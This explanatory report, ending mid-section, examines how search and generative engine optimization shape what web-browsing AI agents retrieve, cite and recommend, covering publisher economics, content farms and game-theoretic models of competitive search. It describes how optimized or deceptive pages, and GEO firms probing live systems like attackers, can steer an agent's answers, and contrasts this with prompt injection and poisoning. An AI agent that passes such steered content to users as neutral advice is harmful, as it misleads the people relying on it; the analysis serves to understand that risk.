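# How search engine optimization misleads web-browsing AI agents without meaning to attack them

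## What search optimization is and how an AI agent reads the web

Search engine optimization (SEO) is the practice of changing a web page, or the links that point to it, so that search engines rank it higher. For about 25 years, SEO was aimed at people who typed a query and picked a link. AI systems now search the web and read pages on people's behalf, and companies have begun to write for these systems too. *Your Search Results Are Getting Sloptimized*, published in The Atlantic in June 2026, describes asking ChatGPT for the best way to set up an online storefront. ChatGPT's top recommendation was Shopify, which sells software for online shops. The sources it cited included rankings from Shopify's own blog, where the company had published at least 60 such lists, all with Shopify at the top. ChatGPT might have recommended such a well-known company anyway, so the citations do not prove that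 these rankings caused the answer.

A browsing agent is an AI system that searches the web, reads pages and then answers or acts for a user. It is built on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. AI search, such as Google's AI Overviews or ChatGPT search, is narrower. It retrieves pages and writes one summarized answer.

### From better pages to web spam

The most honest SEO makes a page better. A clear title, sensible headings and working links help a reader as much as a search engine. Other changes are meant to raise the page's ranking and do little for the reader. The Atlantic gives the example of recipe pages where the cook must scroll past memories of a great-aunt's kitchen, because food bloggers came to believe that Google favored longer, more distinctive articles.

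Content farms are further along still. They publish many cheaply made pages, chosen for their search traffic rather than their worth to readers. Demand Media was the best-known example around 2011, when Google made a ranking change that affected 11.8% of all searches, according to Vice's *Content Farms Finally Put the Fear Into Google*. Web spam, also called black-hat SEO, is at the far end of the range because it breaks search engines' rules. Spammers hide white text on a white background, build link farms (clusters of sites that exist to link to one another) or show the search engine a different page from the one people see.

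Generative engine optimization (GEO) means changing web content so that AI systems cite it or recommend what it promotes. Like SEO, it ranges from helpful changes, such as adding a missing price list, to deceptive ones, such as inventing statistics. Sources disagree about whether GEO is separate from SEO. *Position* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the risks of GEO, distinguishes them by target. SEO aims at a place in a list, while GEO aims at the evidence a model receives and the answer it writes. Google disagrees, at least about its own products. Its guide for site owners, as quoted in WrittenlyHub's *Google Clarifies Which AEO and GEO Tactics Actually Matter*, called optimizing for AI search "still SEO" because Google's AI features draw on the ordinary search index and ranking. That is a good argument about how pages get found, but it is weaker once the model has received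 a page, because a change of wording could then alter the answer without moving the page in any ranking.

The line between optimization and spam has never been settled. *Web Spam Taxonomy*, by the Stanford computer scientists Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, gives the classic definition of spam as any deliberate action meant to win a page an "unjustifiably favorable" relevance or importance, given its true value. It adds that most professional optimizers did this. The industry blog Search Engine Roundtable objected at once in *Web Spam (spamdexing) Taxonomy* (2004), asking whether it would be spam to put a keyword into the company name in a page's title. Taken literally, the Stanford definition implies that it would, because the edit raises the page's ranking without improving the page.

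Google's own test for spam depends largely on purpose. Its spam policies forbid, for instance, generating many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, whether a person or an AI tool writes them. Two sites could therefore publish near-identical pages and only one would break the rule. The policies now also cover attempts to manipulate AI responses. A copy from March 2025 described spam as content that deceives users or manipulates Google's systems "in order to rank highly". PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* dates the change to May 15, 2026, and describes it as an application of existing rules. On the same day, Google (2026) announced its guide to appearing in those AI responses by approved means.

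Regulators do not always accept a search engine's view of what counts as spam. Google penalizes "parasite SEO", in which an outside company places its content on a trusted site to benefit from that site's reputation. The European Commission opened proceedings because the policy appeared to hit "a common and legitimate way" for publishers to earn money, EUbusiness reported. According to Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), penalties that its staff impose under the policy stopped affecting results for searchers in the European Economic Area on August 30, though Google may still rank the section containing the outside content separately from the rest of the site. The Next Web's *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* noted that the same page can now rank differently depending on where the searcher is.

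### The agent's loop

*Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) examined ten AI search products, five commercial and five open-source, and described a common workflow of understanding the query, retrieving pages and summarizing them. The tests used models that are now old, mainly gpt-4o-mini and gemini-1.5, but the order of these steps still holds. A browsing agent may repeat them several times for one request.

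**Interpreting the request.** The system first works out what the user wants and whether to search. ChatGPT ran no search for 75.8% of 1,000 test queries that the Fudan University team built from illegal and trending search terms. Usually it read the query as a statement rather than a question; in about three cases in ten it refused on safety grounds. Newer models rely on the web far more. Using 90 buyers' questions, *AX is the New AEO* (Finder, Elovic and colleagues, 2026) estimates that gpt-4.1 drew about half of its answer from memory, compared with 14% for gpt-5.6. The share was 7–10% in four agent set-ups running claude-sonnet-4-6, claude-haiku-4-5, gpt-5.4-mini and gpt-5.4. The researchers have a stake in the result because they work for ora, a company that rates how readable sites are to agents. A publisher has little influence over this step beyond what the model learned about the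 publisher in training.

Eight of the ten products clearly turned the user's words into new search queries. Google's guide calls its version "query fan-out". A question about a lawn full of weeds may produce searches for the best herbicides, for removal without chemicals and for prevention. Rewriting hurts the ranking of pages that a spammer has tuned to one exact phrase. When Chen and colleagues at Fudan sent the rewritten queries back to Google, 98.16% of them no longer brought up the spam page that had ranked for the original.

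A publisher who can guess the new queries regains the advantage, though Google treats creating a separate page for every variation as spam if the main purpose is to manipulate its results. Brands can also enter the queries at this point without having a page. Mohanadasan (2026), in *ChatGPT Already Knows Who It'll Recommend Before It Searches*, read 60 conversations and found that ChatGPT wrote brand names into its queries before it had fetched anything. This presumably gives an advantage to companies the model already has a lot of information about.

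**Retrieving results.** The system sends its queries to a search engine or its own index and receives a list of candidates. Ordinary SEO has the most influence at this step, since a page that isn't retrieved cannot affect the answer. For Google's AI features, a page must be indexed and eligible to appear with a snippet, the short extract under a search result. The Fudan team also found that most of the systems they tested favored highly ranked domains more than Google's ordinary results did; ChatGPT's share of links to such sites was nearly 50% higher than Google's. This preference keeps out many poor pages, but it also gives companies a reason to get their messages onto large sites run by others. Wen and colleagues describe GEO firms that distribute posts on platforms such as Reddit for this purpose.

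Many systems then re-rank the candidate pages and keep only a few. To see what re-ranking rewards, the Fudan researchers compared how Google and the AI systems ordered the links that appeared in both sets of results. Pages that the AI systems ranked higher than Google did had text in smaller pieces (19% more fragmentation on the researchers' measure), 19% more images and other media, and 15% more links within the site. These are correlations, and Google tells site owners that they don't need to break their text into chunks for its AI features. The findings and Google's advice may both be right, because the systems differ. If a system passes only the best *k* pages to the model, a small gain in score can move a page from rank *k* + 1, where it has no effect on the answer, to rank *k*, where the model reads it.

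The cut-off may help explain why the choice of sources can be so unstable. Wen and colleagues ran 30 pairs of queries with the same meaning through seven OpenAI and Gemini models. On the Gemini models, the two queries in every pair led to different sets of cited sites.

The model may see only snippets, or the system may fetch a page and extract its text, which loses some of the content. For *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) planted unguessable codes in test pages between September and November 2026 and asked AI services to report them. They tested the search interfaces of OpenAI (gpt-5-mini), Anthropic (claude-sonnet-5), xAI (grok-4.3) and Google (mainly gemini-3.1-flash-lite), along with ten consumer apps. No service read text that appears only after the browser runs JavaScript, the code that assembles many pages. xAI's service stopped reading after the first half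 megabyte. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI also reused pages fetched for one user to answer others, so a publisher's correction could take from half an hour to more than a day to reach an answer.

Google can process JavaScript when it indexes a page, so a page can rank because of words that are invisible to an agent that doesn't run JavaScript.

So part of a publisher's influence comes from having a site that agents can read. Finder and colleagues compared 528 businesses whose sites agents could read easily with 528 similar businesses whose sites they could not. Agents built the answer from the business's own pages 78% of the time in the readable group and 56% in the other. In one run, hashicorp.com blocked the agent twice, and the agent searched the open web seven times. Such searches may lead to a competitor's page or a listicle, an article in the form of a ranked list. Agents that operate a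 browser may instead work from screenshots, the page's underlying structure or the labels that screen readers use, which recovers some of the information that text extraction discards.

**Writing the answer or acting.** The model writes its reply from the text that remains after the earlier steps. Publishers can supply sentences that are easy to copy, such as a ranking, a figure or a confident comparison. But a company whose page is cited won't necessarily be recommended. *Why Calling Yourself The Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win* (Ray, 2026) argues that Google appears to have separated citation from recommendation, so a company's list of the best products may serve as evidence for its rivals. If the agent can also buy, a bad source may cost the user money before anyone has checked it. *Shopify Now Lets Stores Pay The Company Behind Your AI Shopping Agent* (Manic, 2026) reports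 that Shopify pays the company behind an agent 0.3% of the value of orders for promoted products, and that stores can add to that.

### What a person at a results page sees

A person who types the same question into a search engine sees a page of competing links, each with its site's name. Paid results are labelled, and Wen and colleagues point out that consumer-protection rules in the United States require this. When they searched Google for the best moisturizing skincare, labelled advertisements and premium brands filled the top of the page. A person who opens a list of the best e-commerce platforms also sees the logo of the company that published it, and can tell that the company is promoting itself if it ranks first.

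People are not especially good at this, and companies pay for SEO because rankings sway them. But people can see cues such as the web address, and the alternatives are one click away. An agent often has the web address too, and could in principle notice that the reviewer and the winner are the same company. According to The Atlantic, optimizers have found that chatbots fail to tell such lists from independent reviews. The page may not make the connection clear either. Minuttia and Convex Works' *Self-Promotional Content Data Study*, for which the two marketing firms examined answers to 18,084 questions about software in 2026, found that only 16% of the self-promotional listicles clearly disclosed the vendor.

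The agent's user usually reads only the answer, not the pages behind it. The answer may list its sources, but few people open them. A Pew Research Center study, cited by Chen and colleagues at KAUST, a Saudi university, found that people clicked a link inside a Google AI summary only 1% of the time. The user also can't see which pages the system retrieved and dropped. A user who distrusts the answer has to start the search again, instead of trying the next result as they could on a search page.

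### Pressure without an attacker

The rest of this report is about whether people who are not attacking an AI system can still put pressure on it that has effects similar to an attack's. In the relevant kind of attack, someone places text where a model will read it, and the model's output then serves that person at the user's expense. Optimizers also place text where models will read it. The GEO firms that Wen and colleagues studied go further. They repeatedly query live AI systems, record which pages get cited and revise their content accordingly, much as an attacker probing a system from outside would.

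The resemblance comes from a shared objective. Suppose, in an example from the same paper, that a user asks for the best office chair and a retailer has hired a GEO firm. The user wants neutral advice, but the retailer's objective is to appear in the answer, whether or not the chair suits the user. According to the paper, honest and dishonest retailers both pursue this objective, and differ only in that the honest one keeps its claims true and checkable.

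"Unintended" therefore means only that the publisher does not intend the agent to fail its user. The publisher does intend to be chosen, and may work hard at it. Gillespie (2017) describes this effort as people making themselves "algorithmically recognizable" in the hope that the system will amplify them. The definition covers a chair maker that sincerely thinks its chair is the best. It also covers one that has never considered whether the chair suits a tall person with a bad back, because being indifferent to a failure is different from aiming at it. It excludes anyone who hides a command to the model in a page (prompt injection) or plants a falsehood so that the model will repeat it (poisoning).

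Whether a page fits the definition doesn't depend on where it falls on the scale from honest work to spam. A link farm that promotes a decent chair still counts as unintended pressure, even though it breaks Google's rules. A page that follows every rule can contain a deliberate lie. Intent is also hard to infer from a page. A fabricated test result could come from a fraudster or from a careless copywriter using an AI tool, and the agent would retrieve the same words either way.

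## Why publishers write pages for search engines and AI agents

It is usually easier to find out how a page earns money than to infer its publisher's motives from the page, and that explains much of its content. There are five main sources of income, and many sites combine several.

### Where the money comes from

Display advertising is the simplest way for publishers to earn money from their pages. When a person's browser loads a page, code on the page offers the empty ad space for sale, and advertisers' software bids for it. The publisher earns a small sum for each ad that appears, so its income depends on how many people visit and how many ads each of them sees. Advertisers don't pay more for a correct article. Display advertising therefore rewards publishers for making pages that are cheap to produce on subjects many people look up, and for cutting articles into slides, because each slide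 makes room for another set of ads.

An affiliate publisher earns a commission when a reader follows a tracked link to a shop and buys something there. If a shop pays a hypothetical 5% on a $200 chair, one buyer among 1,000 readers brings in $10, and ten buyers bring in $100. The choice of subject matters more than the size of the audience, because people who search for "best office chair" are closer to buying than people who search for "back pain". The verdict matters too, because a review earns nothing if it advises readers to keep their old chair or covers an excellent chair whose maker pays no commission.

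AI systems already draw heavily on commercial pages when people ask them about products. Rijo (2026), in *86% of AI best-product answers cite a commercial source, GetCited finds*, describes a study of 106,758 citations in AI answers. GetCited also found that 25.4% of the cited pages disclosed affiliate or paid ties. That figure counts only the pages that disclose such ties, so the true share could well be higher. TechRadar and Forbes Advisor led the affiliate-heavy group. The study's author sells article placements and so gains if companies believe that placements work.

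Lead generation resembles affiliate publishing, except that the publisher sells the reader's contact details. Someone who wants a quote for solar panels or a mortgage fills in a form, and the site passes it to a company for a fee. If each form earned $50 (another invented figure) and two readers in 1,000 filled one in, the page would earn $100 per 1,000 visits. The publisher therefore has little reason to tell readers that they don't need a quote.

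A company that writes about its own products doesn't need an advertiser or shop to pay it, because it profits from the sales the page brings in. That profit can be far more than a commission. Shopify, for example, publishes rankings of online-shop software with Shopify at the top. A fair comparison would sometimes send customers to a competitor, and the company would lose the profit from those sales. If a new customer brings $500 in profit, a page that costs $100 is worth publishing even if only one such page in four ever wins a customer.

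Finally, agencies and software firms earn fees for making companies more visible. Wen and colleagues name Profound, AirOps, Goodie and AthenaHQ as sellers of GEO services, and take recent multi-million-dollar funding rounds as a sign that investors value the market. These firms report to clients how often AI systems mention or cite a brand, and for which queries. An agency can show its client a higher count whether or not the people who bought the product were right to buy it. Clients also have little to check the work against. *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that experts say no reliable GEO playbook exists yet, and that editors at Axios, The Athletic and the Guardian are still working out how to measure their visibility in AI answers.

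### How many visits pay for a page

The number of visits an ad-funded page needs to break even is its cost divided by its income per visit. The following figures are illustrative. At $10 per 1,000 visits, each visit brings in one cent. A page that costs $0.50 to generate with an AI tool breaks even after 50 visits, while one that costs $100 for a person to research and write needs 10,000. For the same $100, a publisher could generate 200 of the cheaper pages and break even if ten of them attracted 1,000 visits each and the other 190 attracted none.

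Real costs can be close to the low end of this range. In March 2026, fraud researchers at DoubleVerify, a company that measures online advertising, described a network of more than 200 sites that they named AutoBait (Nagornov, Geles and Bader, 2026, *DV Exclusive*). They could work out the production costs because the operators had left their code and AI prompts exposed in the sites' JavaScript. Each slide cost 4 cents, so the longest articles, with 56 slides, cost just under $2.25 each. If each visit earned one cent, an article of that length would need about 225 visits to cover its cost.

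In practice it may need far fewer readers. Each slide can hold eight banners, so a reader who clicks through all 56 slides sees 448 ads, and more if they linger, because the ads refresh every few seconds. If 1,000 banners earned only $0.50 (an assumed price), that reader would earn the page 22 cents, and about ten such readers would cover its cost. Most people presumably give up long before slide 56. The operators seem to have expected this, since in their prompt they ask for the most shocking points in the first five to ten slides.

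DoubleVerify's cost figures leave out hosting, domain names and whatever the operators spend to attract visitors. The company also sells a tool that blocks such sites, which gives it a reason to make the problem look large. But it published the prompts, so readers can judge them.

There is less public information about revenue. Digiday's *AI ‘girlfriend ads’ are fueling a new wave of MFA sites* covers "made-for-advertising" networks that attract people with ads for AI-generated companions and send them to pages full of other companies' ads. DoubleVerify estimated that one such network could earn in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Together the networks drew over 2 million visits a month in the first quarter of 2026. At one cent a visit, that traffic would be worth about $240,000 a year. The comparison is loose because the traffic figure covers several networks and the revenue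 estimate covers only one, but it suggests that a cent a visit isn't far too optimistic.

Some operators buy sites that already have an audience. In *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*, Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) investigated Brown Brothers Media, which buys established publications on subjects such as space travel, parenting and business. It then fills them with AI-generated articles, many thousands a month by the reporters' count, to draw readers from Google and other platforms. The company said in 2025 that its sites had passed 50 million page views a month, a figure outsiders cannot easily verify. The buyer presumably also gets some of the standing that the earlier journalists earned with search engines. AI search tends to favor highly ranked domains, so it may favor the AI-generated articles too.

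### What changes when an agent does the reading

All of these calculations assumed that a person was looking at the page. The results change if an agent reads the page and the user sees only the agent's answer.

| Source of income | What triggers the payment | What the publisher or agency earns if only an agent reads the page |
|---|---|---|
| Display advertising | An ad appears in a person's browser | Nothing |
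| Affiliate commission | A reader buys through a tracked link | Nothing, unless the agent passes on the link and the user buys through it |
| Sale of leads | A reader fills in a form | Nothing, unless the agent fills in the form for the user |
| A company's own sales | A customer buys the product | The full profit, if the agent recommends the product and the user buys it |
| Agency fees | A client pays for visibility | Its fee, since it can report the mention to the client |

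An agent that fetches only the text of a page usually does not request the ads, because it does not run the JavaScript that loads them. Agents that operate a full browser may load the ads, but advertisers want to reach people, and measurement firms try to filter out automated visits.

The effect is largest where an independent reviewer competes with a seller. In another invented example, 1,000 people want to know which office chair to buy. If 300 of them open an independent review, the reviewer earns $3 from advertising. If an agent reads the review on their behalf and only 50 people open it, the reviewer earns 50 cents. A chair maker whose page persuades the agent doesn't need people to visit that page. Two extra sales at a profit of $50 each bring it $100.

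If this continues, sellers will probably write or pay for a larger share of web pages, and agents will retrieve more of those pages, even if no individual seller becomes less honest. Reviewers can also avoid the problem by charging companies for a mention, since a fee paid in advance doesn't depend on visitors. GetCited's author, for example, sells article placements. Reviewers who take such fees still look independent to an agent, but their income now comes from the companies they review.

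### Evidence from referrals and advertising requests

The best evidence on visits from chatbots comes from *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, in which Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) analyzed US households' desktop browsing records from October 2024 to July 2025. People went on to an outside website after 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. The gap was nearly the same when comparing use by the same household in the same week, or sessions amid similar browsing. Three-quarters of the households that used ChatGPT never followed a link from it in those ten months.

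These percentages are hard to compare because a ChatGPT session can be a long conversation, and many sessions involve no web search, for example when someone asks for help with a letter. Counting visits instead of sessions narrows the gap to about 41 visits per 100 ChatGPT sessions and 51 per 100 Google queries, apparently because a few sessions lead to many visits. Google still sent 187 times as many visits as ChatGPT in total. That ratio has probably fallen since, as the researchers cite OpenAI's report of November 2026 that ChatGPT's search volume had reached a fifth of Google's.

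Consistent with the argument about advertising, ad-funded sites' share of ChatGPT's referrals was 27.5 percentage points lower than their share of Google's. Reference works, software tools and academic sites received a larger share from ChatGPT than from Google. Shi and colleagues suggest that people still visit a site when they need something the answer can't supply, such as a tool or detailed evidence. Once an agent has answered a question, people have no such reason to visit an article that exists only to answer it and show ads.

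One of their results fits less well with the argument above, which implies that sellers should benefit from AI answers. Shops and other sites that depend on transactions also received a smaller share of referrals from ChatGPT than from Google. Perhaps sellers did benefit, but customers reached the shop later by typing its name, which the data would not record as a referral. Or perhaps people didn't use ChatGPT much for shopping in that period. When other browsing around a session involved the sites of consumer brands, 9.5% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit, well above the average. But browsing records don't include recommendations or sales, so they cannot settle the question.

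Meanwhile, visits from Google have fallen steeply. Chartbeat, which measures traffic for publishers, found that Google Search referrals to hundreds of publishers fell 40% between July 2025 and July 2026, twice the previous year's decline. The large publisher Ziff Davis reported a drop of about 37% (Southern, 2026, *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*). Flynn and Fischer (2026), in *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic*, cite Similarweb data showing that US visits to top news sites fell from about 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026. They blame technology companies for moving users to AI interfaces.

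AI is probably not the whole explanation. Southern (2026) notes in *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* that traffic from direct visits, clicks within sites and privately shared links all grew in Chartbeat's data, so some readers still came by other routes. But chatbots have not replaced the lost visits. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Axios says AI is breaking the link economy* that referrals from generative AI remain small compared with those from search.

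DoubleVerify's data suggest that ad-funded content farms are growing despite these figures. *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) reports that the number of sites with low-quality AI-generated content rose more than fivefold between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, while traffic to them quadrupled. Monthly advertising requests from such pages rose from 184 million in January 2026 to 834 million in September. Because the number of sites grew faster than the traffic, the average site had at least a fifth fewer visits than a year earlier, but many operators still seem to have been willing to enter the business.

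Low costs would explain this. If visits in the break-even example fell by 40%, an expensive, carefully made page would go from 12,000 visits and a $20 profit to 7,200 visits and a $28 loss. A cheap generated page would go from 100 visits to 60, but it would still make 10 cents, down from 50. Its owner could make up for the smaller profit by publishing more pages.

The advertising data do not show that these sites write for chatbots, although the title of the Axios article links their growth to GEO. An advertising request normally needs a browser, and the traffic looks human. EMarketer's *AI slop exposes a blind spot in programmatic advertising* (2026) reports an analysis of AI slop, as the trade calls such content, by the Trustworthy Accountability Group, the Association of National Advertisers and the firm Fiducia. Only 0.05% of the slop sites' traffic counted as invalid (a category that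 includes bots), compared with 0.32% for clean sites. AutoBait's prompts are also aimed at people and call for material that "stops someone mid-scroll". Most likely, content farms still write for human visitors, and agents come across their pages because these are on the open web.

In the same analysis, AI slop accounted for only 1.3% to 2.4% of the open-web advertising spending that the groups measured. It scored slightly better than clean sites on viewability, the share of ads that a person could have seen (77.2% against 74.9%). So the checks that advertisers use to protect their money do little to discourage these sites and may even favor them. Some of the fivefold growth could reflect better detection, because DoubleVerify can count only the sites it recognizes.

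### Two sites and one audience

Competition also pushes publishers to optimize, even if they would all rather spend the money on better pages. In a simple example, two equally good sites share traffic worth 10, and optimizing costs a site 1. If only one site optimizes, it gets traffic worth 8 and the other gets 2. After subtracting the cost, the results are as follows.

| | Rival holds back | Rival optimizes |
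|---|---|---|
| **Site holds back** | Site 5, rival 5 | Site 2, rival 7 |
| **Site optimizes** | Site 7, rival 2 | Site 4, rival 4 |

The site does better by optimizing, whatever its rival does. It gets 7 instead of 5 if the rival holds back, and 4 instead of 2 if the rival optimizes. The same is true for the rival, so both optimize and get 4 each, when they would have gotten 5 each if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example in game theory of individually sensible choices that leave everyone worse off.

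The result does not hinge on these particular numbers. Let *V* be the value of the traffic, *c* the cost of optimizing and *s* the share that goes to a site that optimizes alone. Against a rival that holds back, optimizing pays if *sV* − *c* > *V*/2. Against a rival that optimizes, it pays if *V*/2 − *c* > (1 − *s*)*V*. Both conditions come down to

*c* < (*s* − ½)*V*.

In the example the limit is 3, so a site would keep optimizing even if the cost nearly tripled, to just under 3. By the same formula, if cheap AI writing cuts *c* from 1 to 0.01, each site wastes less, but it becomes profitable to compete for traffic worth as little as 0.04. Sites then have reason to optimize for obscure topics they would previously have ignored.

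AI answers could also raise *s*, because an answer may recommend one product, while a results page has room for ten links. In the extreme case, a lone optimizer takes everything and the limit in the example rises from 3 to 5. However, in the data that Shi and colleagues analyzed, ChatGPT's referrals across all questions were more widely spread than Google's, so the stakes may be higher for a single question without one site winning everywhere.

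The game is deliberately simplified. It treats traffic as fixed, but a clearer page may bring in readers who would otherwise have given up, in which case optimizing isn't pure waste. It also has only two players, who meet once. Two rivals who watch each other for years might both hold back, but that is hard to imagine among thousands of sites when a new one costs a few dollars. Finally, the game assumes the two sites are equally good, so it leaves out the harm to users when a worse site optimizes harder than a better one.

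Tests of GEO have found something like the game's central feature, which is that the gains from rewriting a page shrink as more of its competitors rewrite theirs. *Beyond the Vacuum* (Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds on this earlier finding, which its team at the bank Capital One describes as a zero-sum contest. In the team's own tests, five pages compete for space in an answer by gpt-oss-120b or Llama-3.3-70B, and up to four of them can be rivals' rewritten pages. The team trains a model that reads the competing pages before it chooses how to rewrite its own. That may well help the first company to use it, but once its rivals have such a tool too, they are all back in the bottom right corner of the table and have paid more to be there.

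### Ranking by relevance when authors respond

Computer scientists, many of them at the Technion in Israel, have formally studied the contest as "competitive search". In *Competitive Search* (2022), Kurland and Tennenholtz stress that the contest's consequences go well beyond the need to fight spam, because honest authors also respond to rankings.

Most search engines follow the probability ranking principle, ordering documents by how likely each one is to be relevant to the query. This is hard to beat if the documents don't change. But in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting*, Ben-Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2017) proved that it can be suboptimal for users when publishers see the ranking and change their documents to rise in it.

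In an invented example, 100 people search for a way to kill weeds. Sixty want a herbicide and 40 want a method without chemicals. One site covers herbicides and another covers chemical-free methods. The engine puts the herbicide page first, as the principle requires, so 60 people find what they want in first place and 40 find it in second. If a success in second place counts as 0.8, because it takes extra effort, the total benefit is 60 + 32 = 92. But if only first place earns money, the author of the chemical-free page gets nothing, and so rewrites it as a second herbicide page, which will come first half the time. Now 40 people find nothing useful, and the total benefit falls to 60.

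Suppose instead that the engine tosses a coin to decide which page comes first. The chemical-free page's author already gets first place half the time and gains nothing by switching, so the page survives. When the herbicide page wins the toss, the benefit is 92, and when it loses, the benefit is 40 + 48 = 88, for an average of 90. The coin makes each ranking slightly worse on average but the long-run result much better. Ben-Basat and colleagues similarly proved that in some cases randomness gives users more than strict ranking by relevance does, though they do not claim that it always helps. In a market where junk that takes little effort to produce would fill the extra places, assigning positions at random could easily do harm.

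Researchers also study whether authors ever stop rewriting their documents. They usually look for a pure Nash equilibrium, a state in which no author can gain by changing only their own document. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games* (Ben-Porat, Rosenberg and Tennenholtz, 2018) models authors who repeatedly make any change that leaves them better off. In this model, the revisions always reach an equilibrium under the probability ranking principle, but might not under some other ranking methods.

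*The Search for Stability* (2023) starts from different assumptions and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Each publisher in its model has an initial document, the one it would write if nobody ranked it, and incurs a penalty for moving away from it. Suppose two publishers start at the same distance from what users want. Either can take the top place by moving a little closer, and the other can then move closer still, until the penalty outweighs the benefit of ranking first. The loser returns to its initial document. The winner then moves back towards its own until it is only just ahead, so the loser can overtake it with a small change and the cycle starts again. The two results are compatible because the second depends on the penalty for leaving one's own subject. Which one describes the web better probably depends on the publisher, since an expert blog incurs that penalty but a content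 farm has no subject of its own to leave.

### Ranking competitions with real authors

*Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory* (Raifer, Raiber and colleagues, 2017) combined a game-theoretic analysis with competitions in which students edited documents to make them rank higher. *Ranking-Incentivized Quality Preserving Content Modification* (2020) describes a similar contest, in which two students competed for each query and earned bonuses toward their course grade if their documents ranked well. Both started with the same example of a relevant document, which they were free to abandon, and wrote plain text of up to 150 terms. After the first round, they could read all the ranked documents and revise their own, but they couldn't see the ranking formula. Real search engine optimizers are in a similar position, because they can see which pages rank well but have to guess why.

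The competitions mainly showed that losing authors copy the winner. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) covers several later competitions, including some between programs that edit documents automatically, and reports the same behavior throughout. Copying makes sense for an author who doesn't know the ranking formula, because the top document is the best available evidence of what the formula ranks highly. But it hurts readers, because the collection contains less information as its documents become more alike. An agent may also mistake several pages that copied the same winner for independent sources that agree.

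Because the competitions used students writing 150 words for a course bonus rather than actual publishers, *Studying Ranking-Incentivized Web Dynamics* (2020) looked at how real web pages changed over time. Among other things, it measured how closely each page's vocabulary matched that of the previous period's top-ranked page. The changes corresponded to those in the students' competitions, which supports the laboratory results. However, a page can also come to resemble the top-ranked one for reasons unrelated to ranking, such as when both report the same new product.

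One possible remedy is to rank partly for variety, which should make copying the top page less worthwhile. Mordo, Reinman and colleagues (2025), in *Search results diversification in competitive search*, analyze ranking functions that do this, whereas earlier work considered only relevance. AI may have the opposite effect. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* points to evidence that language models used to rank documents favor text written by language models. If so, authors who notice which pages rank highest have a reason besides lower cost to let a model write theirs.

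### Competing for citations in an AI answer

Dekel, Madmon and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*, extended this line of work to systems that write an answer and cite sources. The documents, the question and the answer are all points in a space in which nearby points have similar content. As in *The Search for Stability*, each publisher has an initial document and pays to move away from it. Its payoff is

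*u* = *r* − *λd*,

where *r* is its share of the citations, *d* is the distance between its present document and its initial one, and *λ* sets how much that distance costs.

To write an answer, the system takes the *k* documents closest to the question and averages them. It then mixes this average with *z*, which stands for what the language model already believes:

answer = *α* × (average of the *k* documents) + (1 − *α*) × *z*.

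The weight *α* sets how much the documents count compared with the model's own knowledge. Documents close to the finished answer get cited. In ordinary search, publishers all try to match a fixed query. Here, a publisher that rewrites its page may also change the answer that the other publishers are trying to match.

Whether the rewriting stops depends on how the system divides citations among documents. If the closest document gets every citation, some versions of the game have no equilibrium, for much the same reason as in the two-publisher cycle above. A smoother rule, softmax, gives every document a share that shrinks with its distance from the answer, but the rewriting can still go on forever if the rule is sensitive enough to small differences. Dekel and colleagues could guarantee an end to the rewriting only when the system uses every publisher's document (*k* = *n*, where *n* is the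 number of publishers) and follows a linear rule, under which a publisher's share rises in proportion to how much closer its document is than its rivals' documents are on average.

The proof uses a single quantity for the whole game. Whenever a publisher makes a profitable change, this quantity rises by exactly as much as that publisher gains. Since the quantity has an upper limit and the model ignores gains below a small threshold, publishers must eventually run out of profitable changes. The argument fails when the system reads only *k* of the *n* documents, because a tiny edit can then push a page into or out of the chosen set, as at the cut-off between rank *k* and rank *k* + 1 in a real agent. The researchers say that *k* < *n* represents the open web, while *k* = *n* suits niche fields with few publishers. The guarantee of stability therefore doesn't cover the open web, where most browsing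 agents work.

Computer simulations with five publishers almost never stabilized within 1,000 rounds under the winner-takes-all rule. Under the two gentler rules, they stabilized in every run when the system used all five documents, and less often when it used fewer. The simulations moved points around a two-dimensional space and used no language model or text.

Stability was not always good for users. Winner-takes-all, the least stable rule, gave more relevant answers and better-matched citations in most settings, though its answers were less relevant than the other rules' when the system relied entirely on publishers' documents. The linear rule is stable partly because it limits how much any publisher can gain. With five publishers, none can receive more than 40% of the citations, even for a perfect page among four useless ones. This gives publishers less reason to distort their pages,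 but it also gives useless pages a share of the citations. As the system relied more on retrieved documents (a higher *α*), its answers became less relevant to the question, which the researchers attribute to the competition.

The model leaves out much of what this section described earlier. Its publishers know everything about one another and about the system, whereas real publishers must guess, and the citations they are trying to win can change when the user rephrases the question. The model has only one question, and nobody enters the market with 200 new sites. Creating a page is free, apart from a penalty for its distance from the initial document. Publishers are rewarded for citations, but an ad-supported site earns little from a citation without a visit, and a seller wants a recommendation. The model also doesn't include whether pages are true, so a false page close to the question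 counts as fully relevant and helps to shape the answer just as an accurate page in the same position would.

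## How pages are made to rank, and how search engines filter them

The students in the ranking competitions had to guess what the formula rewarded. Web spammers have usually known more, because computer scientists published the basic methods of ranking. A search engine typically combines two scores. Relevance measures how well a page's text matches the query. Importance measures how popular the page is regardless of the query, based mostly on the links that point to it. In their 2005 taxonomy, Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina call tricks that inflate relevance term spam and those that inflate importance link spam. They put methods of hiding either kind in a separate category.

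### Term spam, link spam and hiding

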